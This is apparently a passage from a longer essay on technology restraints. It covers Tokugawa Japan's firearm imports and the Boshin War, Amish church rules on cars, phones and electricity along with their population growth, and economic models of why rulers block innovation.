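The shogunate quickly reversed some of its oldest policies. It ended its ban on building large ships in the ninth month of 1853, according to Sakamoto's *The Military Build-up of the Asano House of Geishū in the Bakumatsu Period*. It pardoned Takashima and made him its chief military instructor. In 1855 the Dutch set up a naval school at Nagasaki.

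The shogunate first tried to make its own guns. In 1855 it planned to make 10,000 muskets at an armoury in Edo, and by 1861 contracted gunnery teachers had made 8,000, based on a Dutch model. By then Japan had received newer American rifles. The Egawa, a family of shogunal magistrates, planned to make 2,000 copies of one, along with 25 field guns.

Imports soon overtook this production. An American merchant ship had brought 10,000 flintlocks in 1855 at five dollars each. Dealers were glad to sell muskets that Western armies no longer wanted. A treaty of 1858 put the arms trade under the shogunate's control, but a year later one of its senior councillors allowed purchases in the open ports. The shogunate tried to regain control in 1863, evidently with little success. At Yokohama alone, imports rose from 5,817 guns that year to 102,333 in 1867.

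Romanchev's trade figures add up to about 342,000 guns imported through Yokohama and Nagasaki from 1863 to 1867. Including Kobe and Osaka and extending the count to the end of 1869 brings the total to 607,000. A fire destroyed Yokohama's ledgers for 1866, so the figure for that year is partly a guess. Another estimate is that Japan imported 700,000 rifles between 1853 and 1868.

After the civil war the new government collected 370,402 guns from the domains, far fewer than the trade figures imply. Romanchev suggests that the trade figures included pistols and that some guns were sold abroad straight after the war. About 81% of the collected guns were muzzle-loading rifles, 15% were breech-loaders and only 4% were old smoothbore muskets.

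The richest ten domains got about three-quarters of the imported guns. The Tokugawa had the most modern firearms, about 75,000. Satsuma, Chōshū and their closest allies had up to 60,000. Satsuma and Chōshū were south-western domains that had fought against the Tokugawa in 1600. In the autumn of 1866, Satsuma got permission to buy 10,000 rifles, and it ended up buying 6,598. It also passed about 4,300 rifles and 3,000 older muskets to Chōshū, which the shogunate regarded as a rebel.

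Hoya's list of Satsuma's purchases shows Enfields, the British army's muzzle-loading rifles, at 9.5 to 25 *ryō* each. A *ryō* was nominally worth enough rice to feed one person for a year. Ships cost far more. According to Old Tokyo's *Monument to Hamasaki Taheiji, Ibusuki, c. 1930*, Satsuma's agent agreed to pay 160,000 *ryō* for the warship *Kasuga-maru* and borrowed money from a Nagasaki merchant house to buy it. That sum would have bought 12,800 short Enfields at the 12.5 *ryō* each that Satsuma paid for one batch.

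Demand for foreign arms came to overshadow every other kind of international trade, according to *The Global Weapons Trade and the Meiji Restoration* (Hellyer and Fuess, 2020). Merchants such as Kniffler in Nagasaki and the Schnell brothers in Yokohama supplied several sides, so the shogunate could no longer keep weapons from a hostile lord by watching a few gunsmithing towns.

### How far Japan had fallen behind

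Europe's lead in infantry weapons was more recent than the long life of the Japanese matchlock suggests. European soldiers had flintlocks, but these were still slow, inaccurate smoothbore guns into the nineteenth century. Gunsmiths had long known that spiral grooves inside the barrel, called rifling, made a gun more accurate. But the bullet had to fit so tightly that a soldier almost had to hammer it down the barrel, so rifles were too slow to load for ordinary infantry.

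The French officer Claude Minié largely solved this problem in the late 1840s with a bullet small enough to drop down the barrel. When the gun fired, the bullet's hollow base expanded and gripped the grooves. A British test shows how much this design mattered. Twenty men each fired ten shots at a target six feet high and twenty feet wide.

| Distance | Smoothbore musket: hits out of 200 | Minié rifle: hits out of 200 |
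|---|---|---|
| 100 yards | 149 | 189 |
| 200 yards | 85 | 160 |
| 300 yards | 32 | 110 |
| 400 yards | 9 | 105 |

The smoothbores in this test used percussion caps, small metal caps that exploded when struck and had fixed the flintlock's frequent misfires. The matchlock's burning cord was troublesome in rain, so the table probably understates a rifle's advantage over a matchlock in battle. However, a Japanese marksman might have shot better than an average European soldier.

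Satsuma held its own comparison in February 1865. Experts with matchlocks fired at a metal plate about three feet square from 200 yards. They mostly missed, and the few bullets that hit left faint white marks. Then the Western gunnery instructors had an eleven-year-old boy fire an American breech-loader. All his bullets went halfway into the metal, though three missed the bullseye. The difference in penetration is hard to attribute to showmanship, though the instructors obviously wanted to make an impression.

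Breech-loaders also fired faster. A trained soldier could fire about ten aimed shots a minute with an 1866 Snider-Enfield, compared with about three with a muzzle-loader, and could reload without exposing himself to enemy fire.

Romanchev counts sixteen years from the matchlock to breech-loaders, armoured ships and modern artillery. Japan acquired the weapons in that time, but learning to make them took longer. Hoya notes that Japan could not make breech-loaders and that armies using them depended on foreign ammunition. Japanese foundries also couldn't produce the latest wrought-iron and steel cannon. The Murata, the first rifle designed in Japan for its army, entered service only in the 1880s.

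### The wars of 1866 and 1868

Chōshū fired on Western ships in 1863, and a fleet from four countries destroyed its shore batteries the next year. British warships bombarded Satsuma's capital, Kagoshima, in 1863. Both domains had been hostile to foreigners, but after these attacks they eagerly bought Western weapons.

In 1866 the shogunate sent an army to punish Chōshū. A samurai from Kaga, another domain, watched the fighting at Kokura and wrote with astonishment that Chōshū's riflemen ran forward together, scattered when the drums stopped, and showed themselves only to fire or crawl ahead. They had no spears, and they loaded their guns "through a hole at the back". He may have been watching a specially equipped unit, since most of the rifles Chōshū got through Satsuma were probably muzzle-loaders. Other lords could see that the shogunate had lost a war against a single domain.

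In November 1867 the last shogun, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, formally returned power to the emperor, although his family kept its lands and army. Satsuma, Chōshū and their allies seized the court in January 1868. Later that month they beat a much larger Tokugawa army at Toba–Fushimi, near Kyoto. TheCollector's *How the Boshin War Ended Seven Centuries of Samurai Rule* puts the forces at 3,500–5,000 men against 15,000, and stresses that many Tokugawa soldiers had spears and matchlocks.

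Better weapons can't fully explain why Satsuma and Chōshū won, since Romanchev reports that the Tokugawa side had twice as many breech-loading weapons by then. Following Conrad Totman, he thinks that Satsuma and Chōshū had their best rifles where and when they needed them. Tokugawa morale also fell after the court declared the Tokugawa its enemies. The shogunate had been slow to train its men, and in 1862 it turned down some Swiss rifles because its soldiers were not ready to use them.

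Edo surrendered in the spring, but fighting continued in the north until 1869. The whole war killed about 1,000 on the emperor's side and 3,000 on the other, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Boshin War*. In February 1868 the new government said domains need send only riflemen, artillerymen and essential officers. In one fight in May 1869, a detachment of at most 130 men fired at least 30,000 rounds in a few hours. Yet Hoya found that warriors still took enemies' heads as trophies.

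The new weapons threatened the samurai as a class. The shogunate began recruiting commoners from its own lands to raise rifle units, and Hoya estimates that conscripts made up about half of its reorganised forces. Romanchev thinks this fell well short of a true conscript army. In 1873 the new government made all men liable for military service, which ended the samurai's monopoly on war.

### Foreign pressure or domestic decline?

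One interpretation attributes the changes in Japan mainly to outside forces. *Europe's Advance into Asia and the Meiji Restoration* (Taguchi, 2019) cites the historian Kawakita Minoru, who sees the opening of Japan and the change of government in 1868 as the country's absorption into a world economy centred on Europe. The military version of this argument is that the shogunate could not control British or American warships.

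The other reading is that the old order was already failing. The shogunate could not disarm the gangs or even count the guns in its own region. It was also short of money. When Tokugawa Nariaki, the lord of Mito and a relative of the shogun, asked it to fund rearmament, it gave him nothing. It later had to let the domains arm themselves, even though some might turn against it.

The order of events suggests that foreign pressure caused the rearmament itself. Armed gangs had troubled the Kanto for decades without causing an arms race between lords. Satsuma and Chōshū had resented the Tokugawa since 1600 but had not rebelled. Large purchases of new weapons began only after Perry arrived.

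The foreign threat also led the shogunate to dismantle its controls on the lords. In 1862 it cut the time lords had to spend in Edo and let their wives and heirs go home, partly so that the domains could spend more on defence. The shogunate thus lost its hostages and freed the lords from much of the expense that had kept them from fighting one another. Once a lord might have to fight, the growth-rate advantage, $s$, of a better gun rose sharply, whether he expected to use it against foreigners or his neighbours.

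Domestic weakness better explains why the shogunate fell. A richer or more trusted government might have bought the same rifles and stayed in power, and the domains used most of theirs against other Japanese. Luck also played a part, because the end of the American Civil War in 1865 left a huge surplus of rifles, many of which reached Japan through Hong Kong and Shanghai. Without that surplus, Satsuma and Chōshū would probably have paid more and armed more slowly.

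### How long the restraints lasted

The length of each restraint depends on which rule or activity one counts.

| Restraint | Counted from | Counted to | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms, on paper | Supervision of Nagahama's gunsmiths, 1607 | Permission to buy arms in the open ports, 1859 | 252 |
| Firearms, in practice | End of the Shimabara revolt, 1638 | First bulk import of foreign muskets, 1855 | 217 |
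| Seclusion, on paper | First general edicts, 1635 | End of the ban on travel abroad, 1866 | 231 |
| Seclusion, in practice | Expulsion of the Portuguese, 1639 | Opening of ports to general trade, 1859 | 220 |

In practice, the 217 years apply only to new kinds of gun. Takashima's 300 men were an early exception, but the shogunate stopped him within two years. Serious fighting did not return until 1863, slightly after the 217 years ended.

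In 1860, when leaving Japan was still a capital offence, the shogunate itself sent 77 samurai to the United States, according to Unseen Japan's *How the Samurai Saw the U.S. Civil War*.

For much of those two centuries, Western governments had little interest in forcing their way in, which partly explains how long the restrictions lasted. Control of civilian guns continued after the shogunate fell. In 1872 the new government required a licence for military-style firearms but exempted hunting guns.

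## Amish rules on technology since 1900

The Amish of North America have refused to own cars for about a century, without the hostages, checkpoints and threat of force that the Tokugawa shogunate used to hold back new weapons. They have no police or national headquarters, and any member can leave.

The Amish are Christians from the Anabaptist branch of the Reformation, which baptises adults rather than infants. They take their name from Jakob Ammann, who led a reform movement in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s, and their ancestors came to America in the 1700s and early 1800s. Most speak a German dialect at home and leave school after eighth grade, at about 14. Outsiders often suppose that they reject technology altogether, but they readily buy gas grills, shop tools and some farm equipment, as the Young Center's *Technology* explains. (The Young Center is a research institute at Elizabethtown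 College in Pennsylvania.)

### How a congregation decides

An Amish congregation, or church district, generally has 20 to 40 households, which take turns holding worship at home. Each district has its own Ordnung (German for "order"), with rules on things such as clothing, technology and leisure. Members rarely write the rules down and mostly learn them by living under them. A bishop, two ministers and a deacon usually lead the district, but every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, according to Nolt's 2015 article on Amish attitudes to mobile phones, *You hold the whole world in your hand*. The bishop manages the agenda of members' meetings, so he can delay a change or let one spread by ignoring it.

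Members affirm the Ordnung before the spring and autumn communion services, according to the Young Center's *Regulations*. Nolt thinks this mostly confirms old customs. No custom covers a new device, so a member may start using it, and his neighbours can see how it affects him and his family. After months or years, the district may accept the device or ask him to give it up. Vague rules leave room for such trials. For example, a district may reaffirm its ban on telephones in the house without settling how far away a shared phone has to be.

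A trial gives the district some evidence before it commits, and reversing course is fairly easy while only a few members own the device. But a useful device may win too many supporters during the trial for the district to reverse course. Districts also watch one another, because each wants to stay in fellowship with its neighbours. *The Cultivation of the Soil as a Moral Directive* (Ericksen, Ericksen and Hostetler, 1980) reports that bishops in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, met regularly to keep the rules consistent, and that any change needed the agreement of all ordained ministers.

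Young people usually decide in their late teens or early twenties whether to be baptised. Those who are baptised promise to obey the Ordnung, knowing that the church may discipline or expel them if they disobey. A member who breaks a rule must normally confess. For a serious offence, such as driving a car, the church may order shunning, or *Meidung*, under which even parents may not eat at the same table as their child. Someone who leaves before baptism has made no promise and can avoid being shunned.

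Shunning may matter less than is commonly thought. In 1976 Ericksen and colleagues asked Amish mothers in Lancaster County how often they saw their grown children. Of the 38 children who had left the Amish, 34% visited at least once a week, compared with 41% of the 347 who had stayed. The leavers were older and lived further away, and the researchers estimated that only 25% of the children who stayed would have visited weekly if they had been the same ages and lived as far away. The sample of leavers is small, and Amish groups differ in how they treat people who leave, but these families did not cut off their children. For a member thinking of leaving, losing the community's loans, land and mutual help was probably a greater threat than losing contact with his parents.

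### Owning a car and riding in one

Amish churches judge a technology by what it would do to the community and don't consider technology evil in itself. Nolt finds that they worry most about devices that make people independent of one another. A bishop who objected to motor vehicles told him that people need limits: "When the horse gets tired, you have to stop." Cars would also let family members scatter every day, while a horse and buggy keeps most of life within a few miles of home.

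This explains why the rules often distinguish owning a technology from using it. An Amish man may hire a neighbour to drive him but may not own a car. A shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights but not install them in her house. Someone who has to hire a driver must plan and pay for each trip, so he probably travels less, and he remains dependent on other people. *Technological Prudence* (Miller, 2024) describes an Amish dairy farmer in Maryland who owns a tractor but no car or mobile phone. He shares a landline, two minutes' walk from his house, with two other families, and hires a neighbour's van to visit relatives in other states.

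The Amish are trying to limit each person's control over engines and electricity, not to avoid them as such, so this is consistent with their aims, though critics sometimes call it hypocrisy. By the same reasoning, a company may operate well outside the Ordnung if non-Amish partners own 51% of it, because the Amish partner has given up control.

The rules also depend on where people use a device. Most Amish schools have only a clock, a heating stove and a hand pump for water. Homes have somewhat more technology, and barns and workshops have more than homes. The rules are loosest on distant building sites, where a contractor may use power tools that his church would forbid in a workshop at home. Many carpentry shops run their tools on compressed air from a diesel engine. A minister quoted by Peaceful Societies, a website about communities that avoid violence, observed that nobody has yet worked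 out how to run a television that way.

### The telephone since 1910

In the early 1900s many Amish families in Lancaster County installed telephones at home. Gossip over the lines led to a series of quarrels, and in 1910 the families collectively disconnected their phones. The church decided that callers lost too much when they could not see each other's faces and gestures. But telephones were still useful for some purposes, so groups of families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved their phones closer to their workshops. Even so, some Amish shops advertise 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning as the best time to call, because the owner stands beside the outdoor phone then.

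The Lancaster ban had reached its 116th year by 2026, but home telephones are no longer rare among the Amish as a whole. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) used data from 2000 to 2021 from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Only 44% of speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect of most Amish, aged 15 to 49 lived in a home without a phone. In Amish communities' own directories, among those that included phone numbers, 52% of people in that age range had none listed.

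Both figures are imperfect measures. Some Pennsylvania Dutch speakers are ex-Amish or belong to related churches, and a number listed in a directory may be for a phone in a booth or a shop. But both suggest that the ban now holds well in some districts and poorly in others. In upstate New York, members of the Swartzentruber Amish, one of the strictest groups, won't speak into a telephone at all and ask neighbours to call for them.

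### Cars, power lines and church splits

Disagreements about the Ordnung have sometimes divided congregations permanently. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *AMISH TIMELINE* dates the stricter Swartzentruber group's break with the Old Order churches, the Amish mainstream, to 1913–1918. In 1927 a congregation in Somerset County, Pennsylvania, also split. The more lenient side, followers of its bishop, Moses Beachy, kept plain dress but soon adopted cars and electricity.

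When a church splits over a ban, opponents leave and supporters stay, so there is less pressure to lift the ban. The split also makes the ban look more successful than it was. Most researchers count a church as Amish only if it forbids its members to own cars, and the Young Center's population figures leave out the Beachy Amish for this reason. By that definition the Amish could never abandon the car ban, because each congregation that allowed cars would drop out of the count and leave fewer Amish.

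This could soon affect Lancaster County, the largest Amish settlement, where several new factions have recently formed. Amish America's article on the latest population figures, *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026), notes that the county's Amish total could fall significantly if any of these factions adopts motor vehicles.

The Amish object mainly to electricity from the public supply. Nolt explains that once a house has a socket in every room, the family has in effect already decided to plug in whatever comes along. A family that uses gas for lamps, propane for the refrigerator and batteries for clocks has to decide about each appliance separately. Batteries also don't tie the household to an outside company. Most Amish groups therefore forbid power from utility lines, but some settlements use batteries for fans, cash registers and even copy machines.

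Solar power complicates this compromise. Some Amish use it to charge batteries, run electric fences and power household appliances. Solar panels avoid one of the old objections to the grid because they do not connect a home to the outside world. But a household with enough panels and batteries could run almost anything, which was the other objection, and a rule against power lines would not prevent that.

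### Mobile phones and what came after

Amish builders began using mobile phones in the early 1990s, often on sites that had no landline yet. Since many churches already allowed phones for business, one man told Nolt, mobile phones "kind of became 'okay 2.0.'" Supporters argued that the phones were work tools used away from home and that several subcontractors could share one. Critics replied that a builder would carry his phone into the house in the evening and leave it on.

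The internet changed the argument over phones, especially after 2007. Amish churches already opposed the internet because they associated it with worldliness and with television, films and video games. A phone that was acceptable for calling customers could now bring all of this into the home, and it was small enough to hide. In 2014 parents in the Lancaster settlement asked an Amish businessman who had given up his own phone to warn their teenagers. Many of the teenagers and a good number of the parents had phones.

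He told them that people need the community's help to make consistently good choices. Neighbours can see who uses a shared telephone in a booth and how often, but they can't see what somebody does on a smartphone, so the usual method of letting a few members try a device and watching the results doesn't work.

By 2015 some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania had reached a compromise in which members exchanged their mobile phones for a box that carried calls over the mobile network to an ordinary cordless handset. Members could run the box on a battery and take it to a building site, but it could not send texts or show web pages, and it was too big to hide. The districts accepted this newer technology because it preserved the distinction they already made between telephones and the internet.

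Other communities had already gone further. Mobile phones had been fairly common around Shipshewana, Indiana, for at least a decade by then. In 2017 the Amish owner of a grill at a Philadelphia market defended them to a reporter, in a story retold by Peaceful Societies (2017): "You have to do what you have to do to stay in business." *Neighbors’ social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish* (Shetler and Anderson, 2025) reports that more lenient churches allow phones that can call and text, while the strictest allow calls only in emergencies. Very few households openly had a computer in 2015, though some workplaces used "Amish computers" with filtered internet access.

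Smartphones remain contentious, and there seem to be no reliable counts of how many districts allow electric bicycles or AI tools. The churches' reasoning about earlier technologies suggests how they might approach both. An electric bicycle extends a person's range but cannot carry a family or much cargo, so it is easier to defend than a car. An AI tool on a phone would face the same objections as the internet, and it would also let people privately seek advice they now get from one another.

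### How fast the Amish are growing

In 1910 there were several thousand Amish. By June 2026 about 421,200 Amish adults and children lived in North America, according to the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. That was 32% more than in 2017, when there were about 318,390. They had started 43 settlements in a year and closed none.

Almost all of this growth comes from births. The Young Center reports that families average five or more children and that 85% or more of children join the church as adults. Very few outsiders join. The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that a study of some 263,000 Amish people had found only 154 converts in the past 70 or 80 years.

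If a couple has five children and 85% of them join, the number of Amish adults in the next generation for each one in this generation is

$$\frac{5 \times 0.85}{2} \approx 2.1$$

The Amish population therefore slightly more than doubles in a generation. It grew 3.1% a year from 2017 to 2026, which implies doubling in about 22 years, close to the Young Center's "about every 20 years".

However, an Amish generation is longer than 22 years. Women marry at about 21 but often have children into their forties, and the average age at a birth is roughly 30 in the directory data that Stone and colleagues used. A population that multiplies by 2.1 every 30 years takes about 28 years to double. Anderson's estimate of 6.1 children per woman fits better. With 85% retention, the population would multiply by 2.6 each generation and double in about 22 years, so five children is probably a low estimate.

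Growth may also be slowing. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2025* (2025) gives a population of 177,910 in 2000, which implies a doubling time of about 20 years from 2000 to 2017. In the most recent year the population grew by only 2.5%, and at that rate it would take 28 years to double. One year of estimates is weak evidence, though, since changes in counting methods can affect the total. The estimate for Holmes County, Ohio, the second-largest settlement, fell slightly that year even though the county gained ten districts.

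### Does selection favour strict churches?

Children usually join their parents' church, and churches differ in how many children they have and keep. These are the conditions for selection, so stricter churches should slowly make up a growing share of the Amish if they have and keep more children.

They clearly retain more. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*, an article in *Quaker Theology*, gives figures for Ohio in 2005. The Andy Weaver Amish, who broke away from the mainstream in the 1950s, are the strictest of the three groups below. The New Order, which formed in the 1960s, is the most lenient. The last column applies the earlier calculation, assuming for simplicity that women in every group have six children.

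| Group | Retention, 2005 | Adults in the next generation per adult now |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Weaver | 97% | 2.9 |
| Old Order | 86% | 2.6 |
| New Order | 60% | 1.8 |

If a generation lasts 30 years, the Andy Weaver churches would have a growth-rate advantage (the $s$ used earlier) of about 0.4% a year over the Old Order and 1.6% over the New Order. At 0.4%, the ratio of their numbers to the Old Order's would take more than 170 years to double.

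Birth rates widen the gap. Stone and colleagues calculated that a woman married throughout her childbearing years would have 8.4 children among all Pennsylvania Dutch speakers and 11.2 among those on farms without phones, who are probably the most traditional. Actual families are smaller because women marry after their childbearing years begin. The wider samples also showed modest signs of birth control, while the farm group showed none. The farm sample was small, but earlier studies in Ohio had also found larger families in stricter churches.

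It is less clear that strict rules cause the high retention. Donald Kraybill, a leading scholar of the Amish, explains in MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* that conservative groups tend to live in more secluded places, where the outside world can seem distant and intimidating. The most progressive groups, which lose about half their children, live much like neighbouring churches that permit cars, so leaving requires less change. Seclusion could explain some of the retention that appears to come from the rules. But Kraybill's point also suggests how a rule could help retention, since a child who has never used a computer or attended high school has more to learn before he can live comfortably elsewhere.

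The rates at which people have left the Amish are consistent with this. Ericksen and colleagues traced the descendants of Christian Fisher, an ancestor of nearly all the Lancaster Amish. In the oldest group, 28% of those with Amish parents had left. The rate fell to 18% for people born in the 1910s and rose to 24% for those born in the 1930s. More recent rates are around 15% or less, even though life outside now differs much more from Amish life.

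Selection alone would eventually make the strict churches dominant, but lenient churches still had about 85% of the households in the main Holmes County directory in 2015. The directory leaves out about 20 Swartzentruber districts, and adding them would bring the strict share to only about a fifth. Nobody seems to have measured the starting shares, so we can't tell from these figures how much the strict groups have gained. Selection probably does favour strictness among the Amish, but churches can change their own rules much faster than differences in birth rates and retention can change the balance between them. With an advantage of 0.4% a year, the strict churches' share would change little in the ten years a district might take to accept mobile phones.

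### Could high-fertility groups inherit the future?

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom observed that the Hutterites, another Anabaptist group, had been growing despite high defection because the average woman had nine children. At that rate, a group can lose more than three-quarters of its children and still keep its numbers steady. He gave the Hutterites as an example of how culture can evolve faster than genes towards larger families. They live in communes and use modern farm machinery, so a high birth rate does not require Amish rules on technology.

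The economist Robin Hanson goes much further. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords* he predicts that world population will soon fall, that innovation will slow with it, and that "Amish-like insular fertile cultures" will eventually replace the societies around them. By "insular" he means resistant to outside culture, which he thinks is the rare and essential trait. He makes an exception if people first develop AI with fully general abilities or end ageing. He also admits that these groups would have to learn to run a whole economy and defend themselves, and that some might assimilate.

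The Amish are about 0.12% of the United States population of roughly 340 million. By the earlier formula, if they kept growing at 3.1% a year while everyone else's numbers stayed constant, they would be half the population in about 215 years. That would take nearly ten doublings in a row. The objections apply to the later doublings, but the first is fairly plausible. Shetler and Anderson expect close to a million Amish by 2050 unless large groups split off, and the 2017–2026 growth rate gives about 890,000.

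Land is the most obvious problem. A reader replied to Hanson that 300 million Amish could not all live in small rural communities, and that moving to cities would expose them to the culture that lowers birth rates. Ericksen and colleagues saw that land prices in Lancaster County were already forcing men out of farming. Among the grown children of fathers who still farmed, 2.2% had left the Amish, compared with 12.6% of the children of other fathers. Ericksen and colleagues thought the Amish way of life depended on parents' ability to set their children up on farms.

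So far this has been less of a limit than they feared. In the directories that Stone and colleagues used, only about 36% of people aged 15 to 49 lived on farms, yet retention has stayed high. Greksa (2002) found that most men in the Geauga settlement in Ohio had become wage labourers, but children did not leave the church at a higher rate. The Amish have also kept finding new places to live. The Young Center's *Growth of Amish Settlements and Districts, 2017–2026* (2026) shows settlements in Montana rising from 7 to 16, although Ericksen and colleagues had written that communities in places like Montana had either failed or given up central rules such as the ban on tractors.

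Non-farm work works better for the Amish as a small minority than it would if they were half the country. An Amish carpenter sells furniture or builds houses largely for people who are not Amish. If most people were Amish, some of them would have to run the hospitals and factories that the Amish now leave to others, which would require more schooling and looser rules.

Falling fertility could also end the growth earlier. Farming families tend to be larger, and fewer Amish now farm. Stone and colleagues found that birth rates among all Pennsylvania Dutch speakers rose in the late 2000s and then fell through 2020–2021, while rates in homes without phones rose over the whole period. This partly supports Hanson, since a strict minority could keep growing after the majority started having smaller families. But that minority would start out much smaller and need many more generations to grow as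 large.

There are few historical precedents for a minority taking over through births. *Cultural Evolution 2*, a post on the blog *Slate Star Codex*, says the outcome depends on whether the minority grows through births faster than the majority can assimilate it. The blog's readers had trouble naming an example, because most population replacements came with invasions. Hanson's example is Christianity in the Roman Empire, but the early Christians also won many converts.

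*I don't think the Amish are the future of America* argues against Hanson that high Amish fertility is no mystery, because keeping women at home and poorly educated is a simple way to get it. That explanation may be too simple, but the Amish growth rate does depend partly on women accepting a narrow set of roles and on governments allowing children to leave school early, and either could end within two centuries. Hanson also worries that the surrounding society might interfere. He is probably right that high-fertility groups will become a larger share of the population for some time, but nine years of growth at 3.1% can't support a 200-year forecast.

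### What the Amish need from everyone else

The Amish buy and sell in the ordinary American economy. They use modern medicine, and their average life expectancy of 81.2 years is a little above that of other Americans. Non-Amish drivers take them on long journeys, and outside manufacturers supply their batteries and solar panels. Amish churches forbid members to join the armed forces, but the country's powerful army still protects them from invasion, whereas a Japanese lord who gave up his guns in 1570 would have had no such protection.

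They also need the government's permission for much of their way of life. In 1937 more than 3,000 Amish and Mennonites in Pennsylvania signed a petition against a new school law. The most important legal victory was the United States Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, and three fathers had refused to send their children after eighth grade. The court ruled that the state's interest in one or two more years of schooling did not outweigh the families' religious freedom. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because he thought the courts should also ask the children what they wanted.

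The ruling protects the years just before a young person decides about baptism. If Amish teenagers had to attend public high schools, they would spend those years among outsiders and leave with qualifications that made it easier to live elsewhere. The ruling is one of several exemptions that another government might have refused. Since 1965, self-employed Amish people have been able to opt out of Social Security, the public pension system, because their churches look after their own elderly. During military drafts, Amish men could apply for civilian service as conscientious objectors.

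The Amish have received this tolerance partly because their rules impose so little on other people. The rules bind only members who promised to obey, and no district can stop its neighbours from driving or using the internet. Car makers and phone companies kept developing their products. Amish businesses still have to compete with firms that use those products, and after the recession of 2009 a growing number of Amish business owners told their churches that they could not earn a living without a phone.

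## Why some bans lasted and others did not: explanations since 1979

The table below uses the ribbon loom as the example for the guilds because it was probably the machine they fought longest. The example for the Amish is the car. An asterisk marks an entry that scholars dispute or that depends on how one counts.

| Case | Restricted activity | Enforcer | Duration on paper | Duration in practice | Strongest pressure against it | What ended it |
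|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming China | Private overseas trade | Court, navy and coastal officials | 196 years (1371–1567) | About 65 or about 150 years* | Profits from smuggling, especially for Japanese silver | The court licensed trade from one port, out of weakness or by design* |
| German ribbon loom | Using the loom and selling its ribbons | Guilds, town councils and the emperor | 64 years until Prussia's permission (1685–1749), 80 until Saxony's | Several decades in guild workshops*, hardly at all in the ribbon market | Cheaper ribbons from Basel and other towns | Governments legalised the loom and then subsidised it |
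| Tokugawa Japan | Making, buying and using guns | Shogunate and regional lords | 252 years (1607–1859) | 217 years (1638–1855), for new kinds of gun only* | Western warships, then rivalry between lords | Mass imports of foreign rifles |
| Amish | Owning a car | Church districts | About a century so far | About a century so far* | Convenience and business competition | Still in force |

The Ming figure depends on whether private trade was still rare in 1500. The Japanese figure leaves out the old matchlocks that villagers kept throughout. The Amish entry is partly true by definition, since a church that allows cars usually stops counting as Amish.

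### Cardwell's Law

Perrin argued in 1979 that the Japanese chose to give up the gun. If so, other countries could learn little from Japan about their own prospects. Several later writers looked for causes that could operate in any country.

Cardwell's Law, named after the British historian Donald Cardwell, holds that any society left on its own will be technologically creative for only short periods (SKMurphy, *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell’s Law*, 2012). In *Cardwell's Law and the political economy of technological progress* (1994), the economic historian Joel Mokyr proposed that the cause is political, because people whose interests are threatened by new techniques form pressure groups and try to get the government to suppress the innovation.

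Mokyr simulated this struggle with urn models, in which each draw from an urn can change the mix of balls and so the odds of later draws. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy always ended up in permanent stagnation. But the law did not hold for a world of several competing economies, even if it held for each of them separately.

A lone economy cannot escape stagnation, so the risk accumulates over generations. Suppose a creative society has a 10% chance in each generation of stagnating for good. After 20 generations, the chance that it is still creative is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If there were ten such societies with no contact, the chance that at least one was still creative would be about 73%, but all ten would eventually stagnate. Invention can continue indefinitely only if creative societies can revive stagnant ones.

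Swiss and Dutch competition led Prussia to legalise the ribbon loom, much as the later model of rival towns by Desmet and colleagues would predict. Japan roughly fits too, since it was nearly closed and its guns barely changed until foreigners arrived. However, no group that stood to lose from better guns seems to have lobbied for the freeze.

Mokyr's mechanism fits Ming China least well. The sea ban came from the founding emperor rather than a pressure group, and the best-organised interest group on the coast, the wealthy families behind the smugglers, worked against it. If Siu is right that the early court wanted the profits of sea trade for itself, the court could count as an incumbent protecting its income, but that motive weakened after the state voyages stopped.

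Mokyr saw some value in resistance. *Technological Inertia in Economic History* describes it as a limit on selection among techniques, which often causes people to pass over favourable "mutations", but Mokyr held that creativity needs some rules of this kind, even if they do not produce the best result. If so, some freezing is normal in any society, and the question is why it sometimes becomes total.

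### When a ruler blocks a technology

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson doubted that lost income could explain why groups block new technologies. They argued that a group strong enough to stop a technology could instead allow it and take a share of the gains, provided the group stayed as strong afterwards. It therefore has a reason to block the technology only if adoption would weaken its hold on power.

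In each round of their model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology. Adopting it costs nothing and multiplies output by $\alpha$. Chance then determines how much it would cost the country to replace him. The citizens see this cost and decide whether to keep him. If they replace him, the new ruler always adopts the technology, because he has already won power and more output means more tax. The ruler in power at the end of the round collects the tax, and a deposed ruler gets nothing from then on.

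The average cost of replacing the ruler after he adopts the technology is $\mu$, measured as a fraction of the country's output. If he blocks it, the average cost is $\gamma\mu$, where $\gamma$ is at least 1. A large $\mu$ means the ruler is well entrenched, and a large $\gamma$ means the new technology would destroy much of his advantage, perhaps by enriching his rivals or stirring up unrest in places where he has not stationed troops. The actual cost can be up to 0.5 above or below the average, so it can be negative, for instance if the ruler is incompetent.

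If the ruler has adopted the technology, a challenger has nothing extra to offer, and the citizens replace him only if the cost is below zero. If he has blocked it, a challenger brings a gain of $\alpha - 1$, and they replace him if the cost is below that. His chance of staying in power is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu$ if he adopts and $\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma\mu - (\alpha - 1)$ if he blocks, with each figure kept between 0 and 1. Staying in power is worth $\alpha$ times as much with the new technology, so he adopts if

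$$\alpha\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu\right) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma\mu - (\alpha - 1)$$

Suppose the technology raises output by 20% ($\alpha = 1.2$) and blocking it would triple the ruler's advantage ($\gamma = 3$). The "value" columns show his chance of staying in power multiplied by what power is worth, where power under the old technology is worth 1.

| Ruler's advantage, $\mu$ | Stays in power if he adopts | Stays in power if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
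|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (strongly contested) | 55% | 45% | 0.66 | 0.45 | Adopts |
| 0.20 (in between) | 70% | 90% | 0.84 | 0.90 | Blocks |
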